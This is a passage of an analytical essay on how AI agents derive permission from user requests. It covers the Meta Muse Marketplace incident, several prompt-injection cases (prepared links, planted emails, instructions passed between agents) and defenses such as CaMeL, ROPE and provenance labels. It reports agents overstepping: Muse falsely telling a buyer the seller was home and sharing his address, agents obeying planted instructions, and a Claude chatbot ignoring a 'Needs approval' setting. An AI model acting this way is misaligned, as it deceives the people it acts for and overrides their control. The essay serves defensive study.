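In late September 2026, something similar to Alice's case happened to a real seller, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto. He let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot of Muse's report to Robb. A buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave him a negative rating.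 Robb said that Muse had also accepted a lowball price, and that he heard about all this only late that night.

David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, responded that Meta's past investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that those findings didn't establish what had happened to Robb. Robb's screenshots didn't prove that Muse had exceeded a permission either.

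In October, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reported that Robb had asked Muse to handle inquiries about the keyboard and had given it his building's address for pickup. He had also chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could reply without asking each time. The Guardian had reviewed messages from the exchange. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. When he went through the activity with Meta, he learned that the permission covered a reply template containing his address. Singleton said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls."

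Singleton and Robb can both be right. "Allow Always" was a static permission that let Muse send any Marketplace message, so it doesn't show which messages Robb had authorized. Sataua quotes Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech, who compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". Meta's finding concerns the access Muse had (the keys), while Robb's complaint concerns what he had asked it to do (the to-do list).

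Muse's three main actions need to be judged separately. Robb supplied the address so that a buyer could collect the keyboard, so Muse had good reason to think it could give the address to a buyer who had agreed to a pickup, but this buyer hadn't. Accepting the offer is harder to judge, because accounts of Robb's request differ. A request to handle inquiries doesn't obviously include closing a sale, but Constantin writes that Robb had let Muse handle his listings for the day, which might include it. The message "Yep I'm here!" is the easiest to judge, because Muse had no basis for it and a request for help with messages doesn't include permission to make up the seller's whereabouts.

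Sharing the address was an unforeseen effect of Robb's permission. Muse used only the access he had given it, and nothing about the sale had changed since he set it up. He knew that Muse would send replies, but not that a reply could bring a stranger to his building without Muse asking him first. He didn't authorize that if the limit is what he intended or knew, but he did if the limit is the wording of the setting, because a message with an address in it is still a Marketplace message. On Dougherty's principle he didn't authorize it, because Muse could easily have asked whether he would be home, and a mistake could send a stranger to his door at night. That seems the best verdict, and it doesn't depend on Muse having broken a rule.

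He might still have to sell the keyboard at the lowball price. If the Model Law governed the sale, Muse's acceptance would count as his, and article 8 would help him only if the buyer should have realized that he didn't expect Muse to accept. A buyer who has received an acceptance, an address and a message that the seller is home has little reason to suspect that.

According to Robb, Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer. But a prompt that mentions only the address would still leave Muse free to arrange visits. To prevent that, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first.

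### Does authorization require foresight?

Cases like Robb's suggest a general argument against treating requests as permission:

1. A user authorizes an action only if she agrees to it.
2. Nobody can agree to an action that she can't foresee.
3. Users can't foresee many of the actions that their agents take.
4. So users don't authorize those actions.

Some lawyers make a narrower version of the argument about contracts. *Agentic commerce*, a discussion of AI purchases by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. But the firm also accepts that people who trade through a fixed algorithm can intend the resulting contracts without knowing their terms in advance. On that view, a user can commit herself to terms she hasn't seen if her instructions determine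 them, as the request for a quarter of the card balance determined the amount in PAuth.

The usual reply to the general argument is that people often delegate to experts without understanding their methods. Someone who asks a mechanic to fix a noise in her car can't foresee that he will take out the gearbox. A taxpayer may have no idea which forms her accountant will file. Nobody concludes that the mechanic and the accountant acted without permission, because their clients agreed to a kind of work and left the steps to someone who understood them better.

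This reply refutes premise 2 if "foresee" means being able to list the steps. The premise is more plausible if "foresee" means having a fair idea of what sort of thing will happen and what the consequences could be, but premise 3 then applies to far fewer cases. Alice can foresee in this sense that her agent will fill in forms and pay a fee, even though she couldn't describe a single tool call. She can't foresee that her home address will be listed, and the argument succeeds in that case.

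The comparison with experts is also limited, because experts don't know more than their clients about what the clients want. People defer to a mechanic because he knows more than they do about gearboxes, but he doesn't know whether the owner would rather spend $900 on repairs or sell the car, so he phones her before starting an expensive job. An agent may likewise know far more than Alice about registering names, and it can choose the technical settings without consulting her. But it doesn't know better than she does whether she minds strangers knowing where she lives. Robb could sensibly leave the wording of replies to Muse, but Muse had no expertise about when he wanted visitors.

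Expertise seems especially relevant to choosing means the user did not foresee, but it has limits here too. Suppose the mechanic finds the owner's house keys in the glove compartment and knows that she keeps a spare part at home. He may not let himself in to fetch it, even if that would finish the repair she asked for sooner, because she trusted him only with the car. The password in Alice's notes is like the house keys. An agent's skill at registering names is a reason to let it decide how to use the access it has for the task, but not a reason to let it collect more.

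The price falls somewhere in between. How much the name is worth is for Alice to decide, but few customers would want a phone call about $15. If the price had risen from $15 to $1,500, the agent should have asked, even if her request allowed the purchase. A spending limit like those in AP2's mandates would have settled the question of price, but Alice could hardly have set a limit for a public directory she had never heard of.

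Experts and their clients also rely on customs to know what to expect. Most car owners know that a garage will call before it does major work, and a mechanic who doesn't call can't easily claim that the owner agreed to it. Personal agents are too new to have many customs like that. Robb expected a second question before a visit, but Meta had built a permission that didn't require one. When expectations differ, it seems fair to go by the user's, as long as they are reasonable. Meta designed the permission and could find out exactly what it allowed, while Robb learned about the template only after the buyer had left.

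## Requests that contain someone else's words

Systems that derive permissions from a request usually trust what the user types and distrust everything else the agent reads. This works well when the user writes the whole message. But users also paste in emails, tell agents to follow instructions from other people, and click links that fill in a request for them. Someone else's words then appear where the system expects the user's own.

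### Who is asking?

Suppose a manager called Maya emails an employee: "Please send the third-quarter figures to our auditor at the address below, and move Thursday's review to 3 p.m." Whether an agent may do these things depends on how the email reaches it.

The employee might paste Maya's email into a message and write "make this more polite" above it. The only instruction to the agent is the employee's request to edit the email. If the agent sent the figures, it would be acting on a sentence the employee supplied only as text to edit. The employee hasn't authorized that, even though the sentence is in her message and is worded as a request.

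If the employee writes "do what my manager's email asks", she adopts the detailed instructions in the email, even though Maya wrote them. She has authorized both tasks, at least if they are the kind of thing she could expect the email to contain.

If she instead asks for a summary of her unread mail and the agent finds Maya's email while preparing it, she has authorized only the summary, even if she would gladly have sent the figures after reading the email. Maya's email has no more authority than an attacker's message in the same inbox. She also hasn't authorized an instruction on page 31 of a document that she pastes without reading to the end.

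Finally, someone else can put words into the box where the user types. A prepared link can open an assistant with a request already filled in. Some AI browsers accept web addresses and requests in the same bar, so they can treat a faulty address as a request. Whoever prepared the text is the author of the request. The user only meant to open a page, so that is all she has authorized. But if the software waits after filling in the request, and she reads it and presses Send, she has adopted it.

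A rule that trusts only the user's message gives the right answer for the unread mail. It can go wrong with pasted text and prepared links, and it is too strict when the user has adopted Maya's instructions.

### Links that write the request

Security researchers have found this weakness in several products. In August 2025, the security company LayerX told Perplexity that its Comet browser treated instructions in a prepared link as the user's own, which could expose data from services the user had connected. LayerX says Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and closed the report.

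Varonis, another security company, found a similar problem in the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot. One click on a genuine Microsoft link could start a request the user had not written and extract personal information. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. In October 2025, NeuralTrust showed that OpenAI's Atlas browser could make the address-bar mistake. All three were demonstrations by researchers, not known thefts.

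*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection in general is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Prepared links should be among the easier cases, though, because the browser can identify text that came from a link, show it to the user, and wait for the user to send it.

Such mistakes can also defeat a second model that checks the agent's work. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, was more lenient once an instruction appeared in the user's message. A reviewer that treats the user's words as evidence of permission therefore has to distinguish them from other people's words in her message.

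### Where the paste ends

Pasted text is harder, because the model usually receives the whole message as one block. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tests whether models detect where pasted text stops and the user starts typing again. Each of its 300 examples has an editing instruction, a text to edit, and a short remark from the user that doesn't belong in the text. A model fails if the remark's meaning appears in the edited version. In one example, the user remarked "I barely slept last night," and the model added a mention of a sleepless night to the technical question it was editing.

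All 20 models made this mistake, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7% when the remark came on the line after the pasted text. The results for three of the strongest models tested were:

| Model | Remark on the next line | Markers around the paste | Markers and an instruction to leave out other text | Remark written to fit the paste, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 56.0% |
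| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% |

Adding a blank line didn't significantly help any model, while markers helped 19 of the 20. The extra instruction nearly eliminated the error in most models, but with it, 16 of 50 programs that Opus edited were no longer valid code, compared with none when there was no remark to leave out.

These models mistook the user's words for pasted text, which is the reverse of what happens in an attack. The remarks also contained no requests, so the rates don't show how often a model would obey a pasted instruction. But both mistakes come from failing to track which words are the user's, so the last column is worrying. It suggests that models judge where words came from partly by how well they fit, and an attacker can write sentences that sound like a user.

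Anthropic has begun to record which parts of a request were pasted. Since September 2026, Claude Code's chat box in VS Code, a popular code editor, has marked any paste with more than 800 characters or more than two line breaks. Panthi and colleagues calculate that this rule would leave a third of their examples unmarked. Requests that are dictated or sent by other software have no record of pasting.

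Pasting is also an imperfect sign of who wrote something. A user might write a request in a notes app and paste it in, in which case all the pasted text is her own. If her draft quotes Maya's email, the marker for pasted text will cover both her words and Maya's.

### The manager's email in three systems

Conseca, the Google system that writes a policy for each request, has to do so before the agent opens any email, so it can't take into account whether Maya will ask for a file, a meeting or a deletion. Tsai and Bagdasarian use almost the same request, to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, as an example of what Conseca can't predict. A policy broad enough to allow the message to the auditor could also allow actions an attacker requests.

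In its test, Conseca let the agent obey the planted email for only one request, "perform the tasks in urgent emails". The wording of the request supports that decision. But unlike "my manager's email", "urgent emails" doesn't identify an author, so anyone can get an email into that category by making it sound urgent. A user who tells her agent to follow every email in such a category lets strangers give it orders, probably without meaning to.

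Zhu and Wang's gateway accepts only the authenticated user message as a source of authority, so even the agent's earlier replies can't authorize anything. If a user asks for a summary of an attachment that contains an instruction to export all records, the certificate covers only the summary.

Zhu and Wang don't discuss the manager's email, but their treatment of requests with several steps suggests that the gateway would first issue a certificate for finding and reading the email. The agent would then show the employee what Maya wants, and the gateway would issue certificates for the two tasks once the employee had confirmed them. This is safe, but the employee has to go through the email's contents herself, which she may have been trying to avoid.

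The gateway would be less safe if she pasted the email into her message, because authentication shows whose account sent a message, not who wrote each sentence in it. Zhu and Wang assume that something has already separated the user's words from everyone else's.

In PAuth, Sharma and colleagues describe a user who wants her card balance sent to the third email address in a contacts file. The mail service marks the address as unknown, so it will ask her about any address the agent supplies. The agent can avoid this question by first looking up the address and rewriting the task to include it, highlighted. The user then checks and signs the new text.

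In Maya's email, the actions are unknown as well as the values, so the services would ask the employee about both calls unless the agent first rewrote her request to spell out the two tasks. The highlighting would show her where to look, but not whether the auditor's address is the one Maya gave. An agent controlled by an attacker could insert a different address, and she would have to open the email to find out.

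### Plans made before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds the separation between instructions and material into the agent. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the emails or web pages, and writes the whole task as a short program. A second, "quarantined" model extracts values from the untrusted content but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Policies can check these tags before a tool call goes ahead.

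*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which an agent answers an email containing a planted instruction. The instruction can't change the subject or body of the reply, because the planner wrote those. But the recipient's address came from the untrusted email, so it keeps its untrusted tag, and the agent may send the reply there only if a policy allows it.

For Maya's email, the planner can include steps to fetch the message and extract an address. It can't include a step to send the figures, because her request for them is in the email, which it hasn't read. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this a fundamental limitation. If the planner read the email, it would lose the isolation that protects it. Narisetty and colleagues write that CaMeL and similar systems currently handle such tasks by asking the user to endorse the action, and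 object that this tires users and gives attackers a chance to deceive them.

The planner could instead prepare for several possible emails, with one branch for sending a file and another for moving a meeting. Foerster and colleagues do something similar for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on the AgentDojo tasks. Planted text can't add a step to such a plan, but it can steer the agent to a step already in the plan. In one of their attacks, the agent clicked on an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice.

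With a plan like this, Maya could choose from a list of options the planner had drawn up from the employee's request. That would be a reasonable way to delegate, as long as the list contained only options the employee would let Maya choose.

### Trusting a named sender

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that such a request often names the person to trust. A model reads the request without seeing any untrusted content and picks out the sources the user mentioned. If the user tells the agent to follow John's email, the system will accept a payee or an address from messages sent from John's authenticated account. Ordinary software checks each sensitive value before the agent acts. An attacker can claim to be John in an email but can't send it from John's account.

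They require both that a text is genuine and that the user chose its source. A signed advertisement may be genuine, but that doesn't authorize the user's agent to follow its instructions.

In one test, a user says that John has just emailed about updating a GitHub repository and asks the agent to follow his instructions. One rival system blocked the first step because it had made its plan before the agent read the email. Another hid the sender's name, so its agent couldn't find the email. The agent with ROPE completed the task.

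The test comes from AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which an agent has to adjust its plan as it learns more. With GPT-4o-mini as its model, the agent completed 36.7% of the tasks when defended by ROPE, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. It completed 46.7% with no defense and none with CaMeL. Only eight of the 60 requests leave the action itself open, and all four models tested failed the same three of those. The models are old, and newer ones would probably do better, but these results are weak evidence of how well ROPE would handle Maya's email.

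ROPE also trusts a named sender's whole message. If Maya forwards a supplier's email with new bank details, the mail system stamps all of it with Maya's address. Ma and colleagues assume that the named sender wrote everything with that stamp, but the supplier wrote the forwarded text. ROPE is much stricter about files. Even if the user names a file, ROPE won't accept sensitive values from it without proof of who wrote them, because anyone might have edited the file.

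### When one agent instructs another

An agent can also turn untrusted text into a request by passing it on. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications.

1. One agent read the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address.
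2. The coordinating agent received the result and correctly treated it as untrusted.
3. It then put a summary, which still carried the instruction, into the sentence that told the messaging agent what to send.
4. The messaging agent treated that sentence as its user's request. Its planner read the planted instruction and emailed the data to the outside address as well.

All three agents followed the rule of trusting only their user. The rule failed because the messaging agent's "user" was another agent, which had mixed its own instruction with somebody else's text.

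Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and data separately, so that the messaging agent's planner receives the instruction to send Julie a summary but not the summary itself. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Because the rate was already down to 0.2% without the separate channels, the worked example is better evidence for the new design than the averages.

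### Labeling the parts of a message

The same separation could in principle exist within a single message. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes that the application label each stretch of text before the model processes it, as the developer's instructions, the model's earlier output, direct user input or outside content. The application can do this because it can track which channel each stretch came through. But all direct user input gets the same label, so an email the user pastes in would rank equally with the user's own words, "make this more polite".

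A cleverer model can't reliably fill in the missing labels. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a text claims about its origin, where it sits in the conversation, and what someone has established about it by outside means. Let *Q*₀ be the probability distribution of texts that come from the user, and *Q*₁ the distribution of texts that come from elsewhere. If both origins are equally likely, even the best possible guess is wrong with probability

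(1 − TV(*Q*₀, *Q*₁)) / 2

Here TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An attacker who can imitate the user perfectly brings it to 0, so guessing is no better than a coin toss. A cryptographic code that the attacker can't produce brings it close to 1. For pasted text, the outside evidence could be a clipboard record showing that a passage came from Maya's email.

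Labels can also survive rewording by a model. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), a model's output inherits the labels of everything that contributed to it, and no later step removes them. An agent therefore can't make an attacker's note look trusted by rewording it.

However, no software can trace someone else's words once the user has read them and put them in her own request. If the employee reads Maya's email and types "send the figures to the auditor at this address", the software will label the sentence as the employee's. That label is right because she has made the instruction her own. If the email was forged, the employee has been deceived and may have good grounds to undo the result, but the agent did what she told it to do.

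Approval of a summary is harder to label. Suppose the agent writes, "Maya wants the figures sent to the auditor and the review moved. Shall I go ahead?" and the employee says yes. If her answer removes the untrusted label, an attacker only has to get her to approve a misleading summary. But if nothing can remove it, the agent can never take any important action that began with someone else's email.

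What the user authorized depends on what she thought she was approving. If the summary left out the auditor's address, a quick "yes" is weak support for sending company figures to an outside address she has never seen. A useful record would therefore list the source of the words separately from her approval of them, and include what she saw when she agreed.

### Adopting a text unread

The employee may have told the agent to follow Maya's email without having read it themselves. People similarly sign contracts without reading them, and courts usually hold them to the terms. In *L'Estrange v Graucob*, an English case from 1934, a café owner bought a cigarette machine that didn't work properly. She lost her claim because the order form she had signed excluded it in small print that she hadn't read.

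American law allows more exceptions. Under section 211 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a term in a standard form doesn't bind the signer if the other party had reason to believe she would have refused it if she had known about it. Courts differ in how readily they apply this rule.

The café owner's case only weakly supports letting an agent act on an email its user hasn't read. Holding people to their signatures mainly protects the other party, who has relied on them, and a person can be bound by something without having permitted it. The exception in section 211 is more helpful because it depends on what someone who knows the text should believe about someone who doesn't. An agent that has read Maya's email is in the position of the person who knows the text, and unlike a seller with a signed form, it can easily ask before anything happens.

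The test for actual authority gives much the same result. A human assistant told to do what Maya's email asks could send the figures and move the meeting, because managers often ask for such things. If the email asked for $2,000 in gift cards, with the codes sent by reply, the assistant should call the employee first, because this is a well-known fraud and the employee wouldn't expect Maya to ask for it. The assistant would have reason to call even if the email came from Maya's account, since someone might have broken into it.

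A person can authorize instructions she hasn't read, but only if she could reasonably expect them and is entitled to give them. If Maya's email asks for a refund that the employee has no power to issue, the employee doesn't gain that power by adopting the email. Maya may be able to grant it, but the agent has to learn that from the company's rules, because an email can't establish its author's authority.

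It also matters whether the text can still change. American courts generally let a will incorporate another document only if that document already existed when the person signed the will. An email that Maya has already sent passes a test like this, but a shared document or web page may not, because someone can edit it after the request but before the agent reads it. Unless the agent uses the version that existed when the user made her request, she has delegated control of the task to everyone who can edit the page.

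References can also lead to further references. Maya might email the employee a contractor's checklist to follow, and the checklist might link to a public web page. The employee can expect Maya to have looked at the checklist, which is some reason to follow its ordinary steps. The employee has much less reason to expect that anyone checked the page, so an agent that finds new instructions there should treat them as information until the employee says otherwise.

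## Whether to show inferred permissions to the user for confirmation

Most of the systems described so far prompt the user when they can't resolve something automatically. CaMeL prompts her to endorse actions that came from an email, and PAuth prompts her about any call that doesn't match the task. A more cautious system could show her every permission it has inferred from her request before using any of them. Whether that would help depends on how reliable her approval is.

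The main argument for asking users to confirm inferred permissions is that the agent can then act on their approval instead of a guess. If an agent asks Alice before it pays her electricity bill and she agrees, it no longer has to predict whether she would allow the payment. Users can also catch misreadings that nobody else could. The accountant whose "this period" was interpreted as one week in June would see the dates and correct them. Confirmation also creates a record of what the user agreed to.

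The main argument against asking users to confirm inferred permissions is that people approve prompts out of habit and often can't tell what a prompt means. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

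People who approve such prompts may then take the blame for the result. Matt Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Meta could answer his complaint by saying that its privacy controls had worked. Employers can also overestimate how much control approval gives them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if human approval is only a formality, an agent is more autonomous in practice than the company's policy states. It recommends measuring how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch faulty proposals planted as a test.

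### Four things to show

The strength of these arguments depends on what the user sees. Suppose she asks her agent to pay a quarter of her $1,200 card balance.

| What the user sees | For this request | When |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | "Read your Citi balance?", then "Transfer $300 to your Citi card?" | Before every call |
| The plan | "Check your Citi balance, then pay a quarter of it from Chase" | Once, at the start |
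| The derived policy | "May read your Citi balance. May make one payment to your Citi card, for a quarter of the balance" | Once, at the start |
| Only departures from the request | Nothing, unless the agent tries to pay another amount or another payee | When something doesn't match |

A user who approves each action sees the exact amount of a payment, which would alert her to an inflated balance. But a long task can require dozens of approvals. A plan is shorter and explains what the steps are for, though it binds the agent only if separate software enforces it. Software enforces a policy derived from her request, but she has to imagine everything the policy would allow in order to judge it.

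Showing only departures interrupts her least. It also relies most on the software's interpretation of her words, because if the agent and the bank misread them in the same way, the resulting payment won't count as a departure.

Current products mostly ask users to approve single commands. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, observe that the most informative displays, such as plans and before-and-after comparisons of a file, appear with the rarest kinds of approval. Many agents don't ask for any approval while they work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically work from start to finish before the user inspects the result. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, report that the 48 participants in the 2025 study preferred to confirm intermediate steps, since one early error can force the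 agent to start again.

### How carefully people look

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 97% of prompts about single actions but rejected 39% of plans. The gap suggests that people pay more attention to plans. But neither figure measures how well they judge. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach.

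A test with planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It let through only six that testers had refused.

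Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own projects would probably do better. However, the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes don't easily explain that decline, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

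Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because a model graded the harm and users who chose different modes may have been doing different work.

People describe their own habits a little more favorably. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so people seem to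 save their attention for prompts that look risky.

### Rules written in advance

If prompts wear people out, an obvious remedy is to let them set rules before the agent starts. Yan tested this with 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, on which an assistant handled email, an airport trip and other errands through 18 scripted actions. Eleven of these were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond them:

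- calling the airport to confirm a flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was traveling

In the first design, 34 participants allowed or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions by itself and left ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the 44 participants. In the third, 35 participants set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

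| | Asked about everything | Model screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The participants who wrote rules got the least protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked both snooping actions without blocking anything useful, though participants couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule.

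They also approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the first design and 46.1% in the second. That comparison is slightly unfair, because anyone who had chosen "never" wasn't asked. The missing answers can't explain the poor overall result, though, since the 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan's data don't show why people became more willing. Perhaps people are less suspicious of a question asked under a rule they set themselves.

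Only the difference from the first design remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also added participants to the third group later to even out the group sizes, but the gap was, if anything, larger in the original random sample. The day was imaginary, so nobody lost money or privacy by saying yes. Participants felt about equally in control in all three designs, which suggests that a company can't use people's sense of control to judge whether its permission screens protect them.

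### Is an approved overreach a mistake?

Yan counts the 133 approved actions as overreach because the day's tasks didn't call for them. But a participant allowed each one after seeing a plain description, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip". The safeguard may have failed to stop overreach, or participants may have been happy to accept the extras the assistant suggested.

The second description fits most of these cases better. The original request didn't cover insurance, but the later "yes" did. An assistant that asks before buying it is requesting more authority, not exceeding what it has. Participants also distinguished between the actions, since in the first design 88% approved the call to the airport but only 21% approved the public post. People who were clicking without reading would have approved both at about the same rate.

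Participants sometimes approved actions they had seemed to rule out. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to a matching question before the day began was later asked about the action, and in 24 of those they approved it. The earlier questions described the action in general terms, such as buying "an optional add-on", and asked whether the assistant should do it "on its own". A person might say "never" to that and still accept a $25 lounge pass when consulted. Others may have changed their minds.

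The approvals in Anthropic's test are much harder to defend as consent. Few people want a clearly dangerous command to run, so most of the 910 testers who approved one had probably not read or understood it. The Restatement's test depends on what an agent can reasonably believe. If an assistant has watched his employer sign fifty letters without reading them, and the next letter gives away her house, he can't treat her signature as proof that she wants to do so. A developer who knows how rarely users notice dangerous commands has similar reason to doubt that a user who clicks "approve" wants the command to run.

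Asking users to approve extras has drawbacks even when their consent is genuine. Participants who had to decide on every action had to consider all seven extras, and still let through 2.8 of them on average. An agent whose maker earned a commission on insurance and lounge passes could ask permission every time and still sell people things they had never thought of wanting.

### Predicting the answer

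A system that could predict people's answers wouldn't have to ask so often. Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict data-sharing choices, using 205 people's answers about imaginary tasks. Its confident predictions were the most accurate, but they covered only about a quarter of the requests, so users would still have to answer the rest.

In about 15% of cases where someone had chosen never to share a piece of data, the model wrongly predicted that they would share it. That error rate was about 31% when the model had none of the person's earlier answers. The model's predictions were perfect for 12.7% of participants, but only 49% accurate for one who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

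Even a perfect prediction of what a user would allow could be bad for the user, because people often share more than a task needs. Wu and colleagues included unnecessary data in a quarter of the permission questions and warned participants that this might happen. When participants mistakenly believed the data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A model trained on such answers may repeat the mistake.

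Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so users' clicks may be poor training data. Their interviewees described approving familiar prompts without looking and skipping checks to meet a deadline. A model that perfectly imitated Anthropic's testers would have approved 86% of the planted commands.

### When a product doesn't ask

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, which they tried in May and June 2026. Twelve of the proposals reduce the work of specifying permissions, for instance by letting users write them in ordinary language. But only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The commercial agents were mostly better at that, but they tended either to ask for permission constantly or to let a model decide with little explanation.

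In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that needed permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance. But in agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a browser on a remote computer, they found no permission settings, and it opened Gmail freely.

The Claude chatbot let users mark each tool as "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but the chatbot created one without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's explanation of its own behavior is poor evidence of the cause, but the browser's log also showed that the tool call was tagged as requiring no approval. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

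If the user had asked for an email, her request covered writing a draft, and an unsent draft does little harm. But she had also set the chatbot to check with her first. A human assistant given both instructions would save nothing to her mailbox until she agreed. The chatbot let her request override the setting, and she could prevent this only by blocking the tool completely.

### Policies that users can read

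Two systems show users a derived policy before it takes effect. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a permission combines a resource with an action. If a user asks to let the agent see her July calendar, a model translates this into `Year(2026)::Month(July)` with the action "read", and she can correct the permission before adding it. The system can also infer permissions from a task or a plan, and it can display active permissions as ordinary sentences.

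AC4A has four modes for an agent that lacks a permission. In Ask mode, the agent requests the permission, and in Skip mode, it suggests a way around the obstacle or asks how to proceed. In Infer mode, a model works out the missing permission and waits for the user to confirm it. In YOLO mode, the system grants whatever the model infers and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman describe this last mode as "not secure at all" beyond keeping a log. Infer differs from YOLO only in requiring the user's confirmation, so it is no safer for someone who always clicks yes.

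Permissions can be specific. In a flight-booking demonstration, an agent with permission to read the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event on June 29. To book flight DL 1847, it needed a permission for that flight. But permissions last until someone removes them. If a user lets the agent change Tuesday's calendar so that it can move one meeting, the agent could later delete another meeting that day. A description such as "May change your calendar on Tuesday" would be accurate but would not warn the user about this.

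In Omnigent, an open-source system from Databricks, a user describes the purpose of a session in ordinary language and the agent drafts a policy for that purpose, which takes effect only after a human approves it. Sinha and Zaharia's *Permission isn't purpose* demonstrates this with an agent that checks the quality of a customer table and posts a summary to a team dashboard. The agent can also give people access to tables, because other jobs require that. The policy for this session allows reading the table, requires approval for the dashboard update and forbids new access grants.

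The table contains a planted instruction to give an outside "auditor" access. The agent obeyed it without the policy, but with the policy in place, Omnigent blocked the grant and the agent completed the quality check. The agent can't loosen an approved policy. It has no tool for editing or removing one, and any new policy needs human approval and can't override an existing denial. This is a single demonstration by the product's maker, so it shows how the design works but not how often it would succeed.

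A policy with three verdicts on three tools is about as easy to review as a plan. Asking the user to approve the dashboard update is more questionable, because she had explicitly requested it. Asking only whether the agent may post it would teach her to click yes. Showing her the summary would be useful because, as Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge, their policy doesn't control what passes through permitted actions. Another planted note could put customers' details in the summary, and she could stop that only if she saw the text.

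### One request, two confirmations

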